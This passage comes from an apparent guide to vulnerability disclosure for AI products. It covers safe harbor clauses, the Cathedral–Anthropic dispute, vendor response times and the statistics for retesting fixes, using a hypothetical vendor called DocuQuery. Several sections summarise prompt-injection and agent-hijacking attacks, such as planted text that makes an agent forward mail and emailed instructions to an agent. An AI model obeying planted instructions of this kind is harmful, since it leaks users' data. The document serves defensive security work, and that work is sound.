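Some European countries have gone further than the United States by writing protection into law. Since 2023, Belgium has let people look for vulnerabilities without the owner's consent, provided they do no more than necessary and promptly notify both the owner and the national cybersecurity center. Portugal adopted a similar exemption in December 2025. The UK's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 had no such defense as of that month, when security minister Dan Jarvis said the government was looking at adding one. None of these laws fully protects a finder in Lisbon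 who tests a server in Ohio, because American law may also apply.

### Terms of service and the loss of an account

A finder can study many ordinary websites without logging in and test downloaded software on her own computer. But most commercial AI products work only through an account, which the vendor can close. Klyman and colleagues see the vendor's power to close accounts, and terms of service that prohibit safety testing, as major obstacles to independent research on AI.

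Useful research on AI vulnerabilities often looks like abuse. A finder who makes the 20 attempts that DocuQuery might ask for sends 20 messages that resemble an attack, and an automated system might suspend the account before anyone reads her report. If she was working in a customer's account, as the consultant was, the customer could lose access too.

A vendor can also suspend a researcher's account in seconds, whereas a lawsuit requires lawyers, takes months and carries some risk of bad publicity. In January 2024, for example, the film artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney, an image generator, had banned him after he used it to make near-copies of film stills and published them.

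*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, compared the policies and practices of seven leading AI developers. None offered comprehensive protection for outside research, according to Stanford HAI's summary, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. The paper proposed a legal safe harbor to protect researchers from lawsuits and a technical one to protect them from account suspensions. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea.

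The evidence that fear of suspension stops research is mostly testimony. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the paper, the speaker describes researchers outside elite institutions who worry about losing their accounts, and perhaps later jobs at the same companies. Klyman and colleagues acknowledge that academics publish a good deal of AI safety research, but say that much of it comes from labs with direct connections to the companies. That is plausible, though studies that researchers never began are hard to count.

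The 2025 proposal that Longpre and Appel summarize turned these ideas into wording that companies could adopt. A company would commit to taking no legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher broke its published rules, so researchers wouldn't have to prove their good intentions. The proposal also extends the definition of good-faith research beyond security, to attempts to produce any unwanted behavior that the company normally blocks. Longpre and Appel want the policy to cover safety and trustworthiness too, because a legal promise limited to security would leave out much of what AI researchers study.

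### What the new state AI laws leave out

Recent US state laws on advanced AI models do little for finders. The disclose.io project, which drafts standard legal terms for security research, reviewed ten bills in seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four of them, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut, had become law by August. All ten regulate large AI developers, and none creates either a new offense for researchers or a safe harbor for authorized security research that uses an AI model.

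The project is concerned that the bills could indirectly affect the tools finders use. A developer that must plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks has another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission to test the system. The project describes this as an inference, and developers were refusing such requests before the bills existed. The bills also concern catastrophes, with typical thresholds of more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A finder's check of DocuQuery's search index falls far below these thresholds, but the model she uses to write her test may still refuse to help.

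Connecticut's law handles authorization best. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, or beyond the authorization granted, that impairs data or a system, so a permitted test is not a cyberattack. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* recommends this definition to other states but notes that it is not a safe harbor, because a developer can still treat the test as misuse.

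### What belongs in the clause

The most important part of a safe harbor clause is a statement that the vendor authorizes the research. Computer misuse offenses depend on a lack of permission, so authorization can determine whether the finder committed an offense. If DocuQuery only promises not to sue, the access may still be unauthorized, and a prosecutor could bring a case. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* list the laws under which the company considers compliant research authorized, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the copyright act and California's computer crime statute. A vendor with European customers would need wording that also covers their countries' laws.

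Authorization may also help the vendor. HackerOne suggests it could distinguish a finder's access from a data breach that some privacy laws require the vendor to report. DocuQuery shouldn't rely on this without legal advice, because the customer whose contract the consultant saw didn't authorize the access.

The promise of no legal action should also cover complaints to the police, since the German programmer's trouble began with one, and it should cover accidental violations. GitHub promises not to sue, press for charges or notify law enforcement over accidental or good-faith violations of its policy. Accidents are likely with AI products because a finder can't predict what a model will produce. For example, the consultant received the suspicious answer before she decided to test anything.

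The vendor also needs to waive any terms of service that conflict with the policy. Longpre and Appel cite bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection" as examples of terms that deter research. If DocuQuery asks for 20 attempts, it can't treat using a script to make them as a breach of contract. The waiver should name the bans it lifts for researchers and state that they still apply to everyone else.

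A finder may still lose their account even if the company waives its terms. Many companies reserve the right to suspend an account for almost any reason, and automated filters don't take the waiver into account. DocuQuery could let finders register their test accounts, exempt those accounts from automatic bans, and have an employee review any suspension within two working days. It would still need the power to immediately stop a test that put other customers at risk, but it could restore the account and return the finder's data afterward.

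A finder may also face legal threats from a third party. Under HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, a company will "take steps to make known" that she acted in good faith if another party brings legal action. This could help her in court, but the company doesn't promise to pay for a lawyer. GitHub tries to prevent such disputes by getting another affected company to commit not to take legal action against the finder before it passes on the substance of her report. It shares her name with that company only with her written permission. DocuQuery could do the same before sending a report to its model provider.

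The clause should also state when protection begins and ends. HackerOne advises companies to protect good-faith research by default, because a clause that takes effect only when the finder accepts terms on the report form leaves it unclear whether earlier testing is protected. It also advises against removing protection retroactively after a disagreement. If DocuQuery narrows its policy, the old terms should still cover tests that finders ran before the change, even if they hadn't yet reported the results.

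Finally, someone has to decide whether the finder acted in good faith. HackerOne opposes leaving this to the company alone. It wants the two sides to try to agree and, if they can't, to look to common best practices. That is fairer than a one-sided decision, but it doesn't help if they disagree about what those practices are. DocuQuery could name an outside security expert to hear such cases.

### HackerOne's clauses and Anthropic's

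HackerOne introduced its Gold Standard safe harbor clause in 2022 and now enables it by default for new programs. On January 20, 2026, it added a separate AI Research Safe Harbor, which protects good-faith testing of model behavior, unintended outputs, ways around safeguards, and robustness (HackerOne, 2026). Companies can adopt either clause or both.

The table compares them with the clause in Anthropic's bounty policy of May 7, 2026. The entries for the AI clause are based on HackerOne's announcement and guidance.

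| Promise | Gold Standard | AI Research Safe Harbor | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizes good-faith research | Yes | Yes | Not expressly |
| Takes no legal action | Yes, and won't report the finder | Yes | Yes, if Anthropic finds that she made a good-faith effort |
| Waives conflicting terms | Yes | Limited exemptions | Not mentioned |
| Protects the account | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
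| Helps if someone else sues | Will make her good faith known | Will support her | Not mentioned |
| Who judges good faith | Neither side alone, according to HackerOne's guidance | Same guidance | Anthropic alone |
| Later changes | No retroactive removal, according to the guidance | Same guidance | Earlier policy still covers vulnerabilities already disclosed |

HackerOne's advice on good faith and retroactive removal is in its guide, while the Gold Standard text doesn't cover who decides. A company could therefore adopt the clause, display the badge and still insist on its own judgment. Anyone who wants the stronger protection would need to write it into the policy.

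Anthropic protects a finder if, in its "sole determination", she made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. It also says it will generally presume good faith if she follows a list of rules, such as taking no more access than she needs to prove the vulnerability and keeping none of the data. Many finders could follow these rules, and Anthropic may well apply them fairly, but finders can't be sure of protection because the company can set the presumption aside at its own discretion.

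Vendors have good reasons to want some control over safe harbor. An extortionist can call himself a researcher, and a company shouldn't have to protect him while it argues about best practices. But Anthropic already excludes extortionists by requiring reports to be unconditional and free of threats. The extra discretion mostly affects borderline cases, where finders most need a predictable answer.

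One of Anthropic's rules may be circular. A finder must comply with all applicable laws to earn the presumption of good faith, but the clause never expressly authorizes her research. If her access was unlawful without authorization, the research she needs protection for could itself break the rule. The policy as a whole clearly invites testing, so a court would probably find some permission in it. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that authorizes the research.

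Anthropic takes jailbreak reports at a separate mailbox, but its safe harbor applies to research on vulnerabilities under the bounty policy. Someone who reports a jailbreak to the mailbox can't be sure that the safe harbor covers her testing.

HackerOne designed its AI clause for this kind of research, and Anthropic is a HackerOne customer. But both HackerOne clause fields are blank in the record of the May policy, so Anthropic had probably adopted neither clause.

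Adopting the AI clause doesn't widen a program's scope, which still depends on the assets the company lists. Suppose DocuQuery adopts the clause but still excludes "model content" from its program. A finder sees the badge, assumes the company welcomes jailbreak tests and starts one. DocuQuery might then reject her report and argue that her testing fell outside the policy. DocuQuery should update its scope the day it adopts the clause, and link the badge to a plain statement of which model tests it permits.

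### Who the promise doesn't bind

A vendor can give permission only for systems it owns or controls, as HackerOne acknowledges in both clauses. A company that adopts the Gold Standard can't authorize research on other companies' infrastructure or bind those companies to its promise. The AI clause likewise covers only AI systems the adopting company owns or controls.

This limit is serious for a product like DocuQuery's, which runs on a rented cloud server and sends each question to another company's model. The cloud host can object to heavy traffic. The model provider can detect a jailbreak attempt and suspend DocuQuery's account, which would stop the assistant for every customer. DocuQuery should therefore ask both companies which tests they allow and put the answers in its policy. If the provider forbids jailbreak tests through DocuQuery's account, finders need to know that before they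 begin.

Other customers keep their rights as well. If the consultant opened the supposed Hartmann contract, its owner might have a claim against her for breach of confidence, and a data protection authority might investigate if it contained personal details. DocuQuery can't waive those claims on a customer's behalf. Its rule that finders use two test accounts of their own may protect her better than any legal promise, because other customers have little basis for a claim if she never touches their data.

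The vendor also does not control prosecutors. Authorization weakens their case, and DocuQuery can tell them that it has no complaint, but they may still conclude that the finder committed a crime against one of its customers. The vendor may also have to hand over records. Anthropic's promise not to sue is subject to its legal obligations, and the company may disclose a finder's name if a court orders it to. These exceptions are reasonable because no company can promise to disobey a court.

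### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral, a security startup, tested many of these points. Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. Cathedral used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic, and according to its draft report, the agents found paths to sensitive information in under 12 hours.

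The agents got in through weaknesses in third-party business software. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), which cites the Washington Post's account of the draft. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records. It said Cathedral didn't reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

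The two companies disagree about how the test went. Anthropic said that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff shut off the access the same day, according to a statement quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its activity. Cathedral said it had kept data access to the absolute minimum, in line with best practices for security research. Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

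The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, to review the draft. He thought Cathedral had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's report. But his view doesn't resolve the argument over Cathedral's conduct, because a finder can discover a real vulnerability and still break the rules.

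It is unclear which rules applied. Chowdhary describes the test as part of Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure program, while Yildirim and 凤凰网 describe a program that pays for reports. The paid program is more likely, since Anthropic had closed its unpaid program's HackerOne page in May. In that case, the May 7 policy would have applied, unless Anthropic changed it before October. None of these accounts identifies the policy version.

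Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of February 2025 excludes other companies' software and directs finders to follow those companies' policies. The rules of its bounty contain no such exclusion, though the bounty's separate list of assets may limit testing in the same way. Anthropic may also pay $100 for vulnerabilities that other companies fix with its help, which a finder might take to mean that it wants reports about their software. Cathedral's route in was out of scope under the disclosure policy, but its status under the bounty is less clear.

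Cathedral's access to data raises a separate problem. Anthropic's bounty rules forbid a finder to read stored communications except inadvertently, and limit her access to what she needs to prove the vulnerability. A list of Slack channels might have been enough to prove the access without anyone opening a message. But an AI agent can read hundreds of messages before a person checks its progress. The rules don't make clear whether access is inadvertent when a finder deliberately starts an agent but doesn't choose what it opens.

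No legal action appears to have followed. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic informed federal officials, but the account doesn't suggest that it asked them to prosecute. The difference between the clauses could matter here, because a company that adopts the Gold Standard promises not to report a good-faith finder, whereas Anthropic promises only not to pursue legal action. The suppliers of the business software made neither promise. Cathedral says that it notified them, and Anthropic kept the affected software switched off until they confirmed their repairs.

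Anthropic's restraint is weak evidence that its clause works. Cathedral had raised $160 million and had contracts with three federal agencies and well-connected investors on its board. Suing it would have been expensive and drawn more attention to the breach. A lone researcher accused of the same violations would have had much less reason to feel safe.

Clearer wording could have settled several of the points in dispute.

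| Question | Anthropic's wording | Wording that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Could Cathedral test the suppliers' software? | Excluded in the 2025 disclosure policy, not addressed in the bounty's written rules | A list of the outside services open to testing, with all others off limits |
| How much data could its agents open? | No more than it takes to reasonably prove the vulnerability | One record or a list of file names, after which testing stops |
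| What did it have to report? | Reproducible steps and any data accessed inadvertently | A complete log with times, including failed attempts and everything the agents opened |
| Is Cathedral responsible for its agents? | Not addressed | The finder answers for her tools and must be able to stop them at once |
| Who decides whether it followed the rules? | Anthropic | A named outside reviewer, if the two sides can't agree |

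The log would have helped most, because the main charge against Cathedral is that it didn't disclose everything it did. With a complete log, Anthropic could have compared Cathedral's account with its own monitoring data and pointed to any missing step. The requirement would add little work for an honest finder, since software that runs AI agents can record each action automatically.

The first rule needs an exception for finders who reach an outside service by accident. Otherwise someone who follows a link from an Anthropic page to a supplier's server and finds an open database might decide it is safer not to report it. Anthropic could forbid further testing there but still accept the report, promise not to act against the finder, and ask the supplier for the same promise before sharing the finder's name.

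## Which response times can an AI vendor commit to and keep?

A vendor's response times apply to every report, while its safe harbor clause may go unused for years. Finders will notice within weeks if the vendor promises more than its staff can do. But without any promised response times, they can't tell a slow reply from a lost message, which was the consultant's problem with the first vendor in the Hartmann case.

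### What a vendor can promise

A policy can commit the vendor to acknowledging a report, deciding whether it is valid, sending updates, fixing or mitigating the flaw, and explaining any refusal. Mitigating a flaw means reducing its harm before a permanent fix is ready, for example by switching off an agent's ability to send mail. These steps take very different amounts of work, so a single deadline can't cover them all. Google's *Security Policy* for one of its open-source projects commits the security team to responding within five working days, but "responding" could mean anything from acknowledging the report to deciding whether it is valid.

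HackerOne's guide to an older bounty for the Google Play app store defines response times more precisely. Time to first response runs until the finder gets any reply, time to triage until she learns whether the bug is valid, and time to resolution until the bug is fixed. The targets were two days for a first response, two days for triage and 30 days for a fix. The guide also set maximums of one week for a first response and two weeks for triage, but none for a fix. Publishing both targets and maximums is useful because a finder then knows how long a step usually takes and when to complain.

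Acknowledging a report is the easiest commitment to keep because software can do it automatically. Google, for example, sends an automated reply with a tracking number. The reply proves that the report arrived, but not that anyone has read it. A vendor that can meet only one deadline should set it for the triage decision.

Once an engineer has decided to refuse a report, explaining why takes little extra work. The vendor should say whether staff couldn't reproduce the flaw, saw no security effect, already knew about it or chose to accept the risk. The finder needs to know the reason because she might send more evidence if staff couldn't reproduce the flaw, but wait for the fix if they already knew about it.

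### What four large companies publish

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all say how soon they acknowledge a report, but none gives a date for a fix. Anthropic states its terms in its May 2026 bounty policy. OpenAI (2025) gives its times in a policy on CVE IDs, the catalog numbers for publicly known vulnerabilities. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frequently asked questions* covers its reward programs in general. Microsoft's *Report an issue and submission guidelines* gives a time for the first reply, and a separate Microsoft guide describes the later stages.

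| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Within 3 business days | Aims for 3 business days | Automated reply on receipt | Generally within 1 business day |
| Triage decision | "Promptly", no date | No date | A few days for a first sort, then up to 2 weeks | Typically 2 US business days, then up to 2 weeks to reproduce the flaw |
| Updates | Best efforts | When there is noteworthy news | Finders may ask if a stage runs late | If there are unusual delays |
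| Fix | No date | No date | No date | No date |
| Explanation of a refusal | Not promised | Not promised in this policy | Yes, and the finder can contest it | The finder hears of the decision |

OpenAI's three-day response time is easy to miss because the company's main disclosure page, as of June 2026, states no response time. In its 2024 bounty terms, OpenAI promised a "prompt" first response and "timely" fixes, without giving a number of days for either. It also promised a detailed explanation when staff lowered a report's severity.

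Google and Microsoft give more detail about the middle of the process. At Google, a finder whose report goes through every stage could wait more than five weeks for the reward panel's decision. Google was receiving around 200 reports a week when it wrote this, and it warned that a low-priority report might not get a response for a couple of weeks in a busy period. Warning finders about such delays is better than publishing a short deadline and missing it.

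When Microsoft staff assess a report as low or moderate severity, they close it without sending it to developers, and its status changes to "Complete". Microsoft warns that this doesn't mean anyone has fixed the vulnerability, but a finder who missed the warning might publish, thinking that users were safe. DocuQuery should label such reports "closed without a fix".

The missing fix dates are understandable, because a vendor controls how soon it reads a report but can't know how hard the repair will be until an engineer has investigated. Microsoft says that developing a fix is typically the longest stage, and that updates become less frequent during it. But a finder needs more updates during a long wait with no end date.

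Deadlines for fixes can still work. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' software, normally gives vendors 90 days before it publishes the details. It found that one vendor's responses to reports on the same product became 40% faster over seven years, and that another vendor doubled how often it released security updates. The team extended only 10 of 2,103 deadlines, which shows that it enforced them strictly but doesn't mean that vendors met the other 2,093. These cases also come mostly from conventional software, where a fix usually means changing code.

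### Why the layer matters

In the Hartmann case, DocuQuery's engineers had to add one missing permission check, test it and update their own servers. A flaw in an agent's permissions can be fixed just as quickly if staff can change a setting. Fixing a filter takes longer, because engineers have to check that it doesn't also block harmless messages. Retraining a model may take weeks or months and can change its behavior in unrelated ways, and the model provider usually has to do it.

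Vendors can often fix a fault without retraining the main model. Between May and August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports about its safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, or training classifiers further. Some of the faults were configuration errors that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Government testing of Anthropic's safeguards similarly led to architectural changes and better filters, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. A vendor therefore shouldn't refuse to set any date just because a report involves a model.

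In the fastest documented repair of an AI agent, OpenAI fixed two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, within one business day. Staff at the US testing center CAISI found the vulnerabilities when they tested the agent in July 2025. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The complete attack worked about half the time.

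OpenAI didn't say what it changed. The attack combined conventional software vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, so fixing one conventional vulnerability may have been enough to stop the attack. CAISI also had early access to the product and an existing partnership with the company. A stranger using the public form might wait days to reach the right engineer.

OpenAI has also fixed flaws reported by outside security companies fairly quickly. Zenity found that an attacker could email instructions to an invisible agent and receive the results by reply. Zenity reported the flaw on Thursday, June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it the following Monday, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI had accepted the report within a day. Aurascape reported a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode on August 4, 2025, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day and patched it within two weeks. Aurascape's dates come from its own press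 release. Companies rarely issue press releases about reports that a vendor ignored, so these cases probably make the process look faster than it usually is.

Fixing a whole class of attacks takes much longer than fixing a single flaw. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated attacks on the company's own browser agent, which help engineers find and patch weaknesses before criminals use them. OpenAI can set a date for patching one attack found this way, but not for making the agent resist all malicious instructions planted in the text it reads.

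Anthropic has likewise given no date for its general fix to the permission bypasses in Claude Code. Patching each bypass separately might have been faster, but each patch could leave the next bypass open. A vendor that chooses a general fix should still tell users how to protect themselves in the meantime and post progress updates at fixed intervals.

Some vendors reject whole categories of reports. In a post earlier in 2026, GitHub said it generally doesn't treat prompt injection as a vulnerability when the user chose to give the malicious content to an AI tool, because the user decided to trust that content. Finders can at least examine and dispute this reason, which isn't entirely convincing. A developer may ask an AI tool to summarize a stranger's code because she hasn't read it and doesn't know whether to trust it.

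### Commitments by type of remedy

DocuQuery already promises to acknowledge reports within three working days and assess them within ten. It could add the commitments below for serious flaws, those that expose data or let an attacker act through a customer's account. Each period would start when DocuQuery confirms the flaw.

| Remedy | First step | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on DocuQuery's servers | Stop the leak within 2 working days, if necessary by switching off the feature | Permanent fix within 30 days |
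| Change to a tool's permissions | Restrict the tool within 2 working days | Permanent setting within 30 days |
| New or retrained filter | Limit the harm in another layer within 5 working days | Filter in place within 30 days, and retest results for the finder |
| Retrained model | Limit the harm in another layer within 5 working days | No fix date, but an update every 30 days and a retest of each new model version |
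| Repair by the model provider | Send the report on within 2 working days | An update every 30 days, including any answer from the provider |

These numbers are estimates of what a small vendor with its own servers could manage, and no study has tested them. The two-day limits depend on someone having the authority to switch off a feature that customers pay for. DocuQuery should compare the table with how long its last few repairs took before it publishes anything. Some laws also set deadlines, and the policy can't extend those.

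The policy should also explain how DocuQuery counts the days. Microsoft asks finders to answer its questions within three US business days and tries to answer theirs in the same time. DocuQuery could pause the triage deadline while it waits for a finder's answer, as long as it asks before the deadline passes. If it expects to miss a date, it should tell the finder in advance and give a new date.

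### Testing a fix when behavior is random

Suppose a finder plants text that makes DocuQuery's agent forward a customer's mail in 12 of 20 attempts. The engineers add a filter and run the attack once more, and it fails. At the old success rate of 60%, the attack would have failed 40% of the time without the filter, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that the filter works.

They run it 60 times, and it never works. If the attack still succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability that all n tries fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A larger p makes a clean run less likely. The value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound on the remaining success rate:

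(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 tries, the bound is about 4.9%, so the engineers can reasonably conclude that the rate has fallen below 5%, but not that it is zero.

| Tries without a success | 95% upper bound on the remaining rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

When the number of tries is large, dividing 3 by it gives nearly the same answer. If the attack succeeds once in 60 tries, the bound rises to about 7.7%, and the engineers know the filter is incomplete.

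The number of tries needed depends on how often an attacker can try. Against 1,000 customers, a rate of 4.9% would still mean about 49 victims, while the upper bound after 1,000 clean tries would mean about three. Software can run most of these tests overnight, so they usually cost little compared with a leak.

The number of tries needed to test a repair also depends on how often the attack worked before the repair. If it worked only 5% of the time, there is about a 36% chance that 20 tries would all fail even if the engineers had changed nothing. With 60 tries, that chance falls below 5%. This is another reason to ask finders for a success rate when they report.

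The formula assumes independent tries, so each should start in a new session with the model version, settings and tools that customers use. If the agent stores its first answer and reuses it, 60 tries provide little more information than one. Engineers should also test the complete product, since a model that resists the text when tested alone may behave differently when it has access to a mailbox and contacts.

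Even a perfect run of 1,000 attempts covers only the attack as tested. The calculation assumes future attempts will repeat the same experiment, but an attacker whose message fails will write a different one. For example, CAISI staff first thought the two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. They then combined the vulnerabilities with a hijack of the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. Repeating the original attempt would not have revealed this, no matter how many times they did it.

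DocuQuery should therefore also test variants, such as a translation, a version hidden in an attachment and instructions split between two messages. It should withhold some variants from the people who build the filter, so that they can't tune it to pass the test. It shouldn't spread the same 60 tries across 20 variants, because three clean tries leave an upper bound of 63% on each variant's success rate. The finder can help by suggesting variants and testing the repaired product herself.

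Changing the tool's permissions is easier to test. If the mail software refuses to send to a new address until the customer approves it, an engineer can check this with an ordinary software test that doesn't depend on what the model writes. An attacker might still persuade a customer to approve the address, but DocuQuery no longer has to estimate how often the model follows planted instructions, so it can promise a date for this repair with more confidence than for a filter.

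### When reports arrive faster than staff can assess them

A vendor may promise triage within three days because its staff have always managed it. Suppose reports then rise to 40 a day but staff can assess only 24. The backlog grows by 16 reports a day, so a queue that started empty reaches 72 reports, or three days' work, after 4.5 days. If staff take reports in order, every later report will miss the deadline.

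The vendor may not notice the backlog at first. The first report to miss its three-day deadline arrives after four and a half working days, so it isn't late until about a week and a half into the month. After 30 working days, the backlog is 480 reports and a new one waits 20 days. If volume then falls to 20 reports a day, staff can clear only four old reports a day and need another 120 working days to catch up.

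A longer deadline only postpones the failure. Under the same load, DocuQuery would be able to keep its ten-day promise for 15 working days. The vendor has to bring the number of reports arriving each day below the number it can assess. Until then, it should assess reports of exposed data first.

AI-written reports have made such surges in submissions common. Before curl announced in January 2026 that it would end its bounty, it received seven submissions within sixteen hours and 20 since the start of the year, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*. At the previous year's confirmation rate of under 5%, perhaps one of the 20 would have been a real vulnerability. Ending payments removed an incentive to send junk but didn't solve the capacity problem, because good reports soon replaced the junk.

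Good reports can be more work than bad ones. In *The pressure*, Stenberg describes verifying each claim, writing a patch, working out when the bug first appeared and drafting a public advisory. Halfway through one release cycle, the curl team already had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities to announce, a record for the project. All of curl's recent vulnerabilities were low or medium severity, but the team had to read each report to find that out. Stenberg warns that the backlog will keep growing unless the team handles reports about as fast as they arrive.

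GitHub (2026) said it faced a growing queue and responded by splitting its bug bounty program, from July 27, into a public tier and a permanent invite-only tier for finders with a good record. The Hacker News calculated in *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) that GitHub cut public payments by at least half at every severity level. The top public reward had been $20,000 to $30,000 or more. A finder can qualify for the invite-only tier by reaching any one of the totals in the last column.

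| Severity | Public reward | Invited tier | Findings needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

Invited finders also get faster responses, though GitHub published no times for either tier. Rewarding past work with quicker answers is a sensible way to keep skilled people, but a newcomer who finds a severe leak could wait longer than a regular with a minor bug. A vendor that copies the two tiers should triage reports by possible harm and reserve the other benefits, such as higher pay and direct contact with engineers, for established finders.

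More severe measures are also common. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, recently paused new reports because of the growth in AI-assisted research, according to SecurityWeek. Google has paused its open-source bounty until 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). The pause doesn't affect earlier reports or those about the security of the supply chain through which software reaches its users.

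Some of the extra reports are valid. Microsoft paid more than $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, up from $17 million the year before, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). Microsoft had also widened its scope, so the rise isn't entirely due to AI. But a vendor that plans only to reject bad reports will be unprepared for a large number of valid ones.

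### Filters and what they cost newcomers

The most common way to filter reports is to require a working proof of concept, which shows that the attack succeeds. GitHub welcomes AI-assisted research but treats a report as incomplete if it only describes what an attacker might do. Anthropic also requires a proof of concept and may close unproven reports from scanners or AI as "Not Applicable". OpenAI added bonuses for high-quality reports in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that a reliable proof helps engineers isolate the bug and develop a fix.

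Requiring proof is probably the fairest filter, because it depends on the report and not on who sent it. A professional with two test accounts can meet that requirement. But the consultant started with one screenshot of what appeared to be another company's contract, and under a strict rule she would have had to either drop the report or access more of a stranger's data. For suspected leaks, DocuQuery should accept the exact wording, the time and the account name, and check its own logs for the rest.

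Even a quick check for proof leaves less time for full assessments. Suppose the capacity of 24 reports a day comes from three people who each work eight hours and need an hour per report. Spending five minutes on a first look at each of the 40 reports takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, which leaves time for about 20 full assessments. The first look therefore has to close or return about half the reports. That should be possible when fewer than one in twenty is real, as at curl in 2025. It is much harder when nearly every report is long and detailed, because five minutes may not be enough to tell whether the proof works.

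Reputation limits save more time but are harder on newcomers. GitHub now uses HackerOne's "signal", a score based on how a finder's earlier reports turned out. People below the threshold get up to four initial submissions to establish a record. If each report had a 15% chance of being valid, the average for curl submissions in a good year, a newcomer would use up all four without a valid finding about half the time. A careful newcomer with one well-documented flaw should do much better, so four seems a reasonable allowance. The limit is most likely to hurt people who are still learning, some of whom would later have become productive finders.

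Stenberg rejected the stricter barrier of charging a small fee for each report. International payments and refunds would have created more work, and the fee would have kept out some people with genuine findings.

Limits on the number of reports can also block experts. Apple introduced a cap and a 30-day waiting period in its security portal, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*. The security company Bynario reached the cap by filing 50 bugs in three weeks before finding a serious macOS flaw that let a remote attacker take full control of a computer. Bynario couldn't report it quickly, though Apple then contacted the company and patched the flaw. Apple lets finders request permission to file more reports, but a vendor that sets a cap needs a same-day exception for severe flaws that requires no separate approval.

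Automated triage avoids limiting who can report, but it has its own risks. In the Chrome browser's program, a human "security shepherd" evaluates new bugs with help from automated tools, according to Chromium's *Life of a Security Issue*. Pogorelec describes how OpenAI's engineers use the company's models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. AI is better used to reproduce an attack than to judge how convincing a report sounds, because a successful reproduction is evidence no matter who wrote the report.

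A failed attempt is much weaker evidence. As in the retest example, an attack with a 5% success rate would fail 20 times in a row more than a third of the time, so software shouldn't close a report because of failed attempts alone. Reports of prompt injection also contain text meant to take over an AI. DocuQuery should run its triage model in an isolated test environment, without access to customer data or other finders' reports, and have a person confirm every refusal.

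DocuQuery can also recognize some newcomers without a reputation score. The consultant was working in a paying customer's account, so a report form inside the product could confirm this automatically and exempt her from any submission limit. Finders without an account could still use the public form, which would accept a few reports before applying the limit.

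## When may a finding be published, and who else must be told?

A finder who reports a flaw usually wants to publish it eventually, to warn users or to get credit. Most vendors want her to wait until they have a fix, and some want her never to publish. Close to half of the disclosure documents that Piao and colleagues collected give no guidance on publication, so many finders have to negotiate it case by case.

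### Deadlines, consent and permanent confidentiality

Under a deadline, the finder reports privately and publishes after a fixed period, whether or not the vendor has a fix. Google Project Zero's 90-day deadline is a well-known example. Under a consent rule, she may publish only when the vendor agrees, and the vendor may never have to name a date. Under permanent confidentiality, she signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids her from discussing the finding even after the vendor has fixed it.

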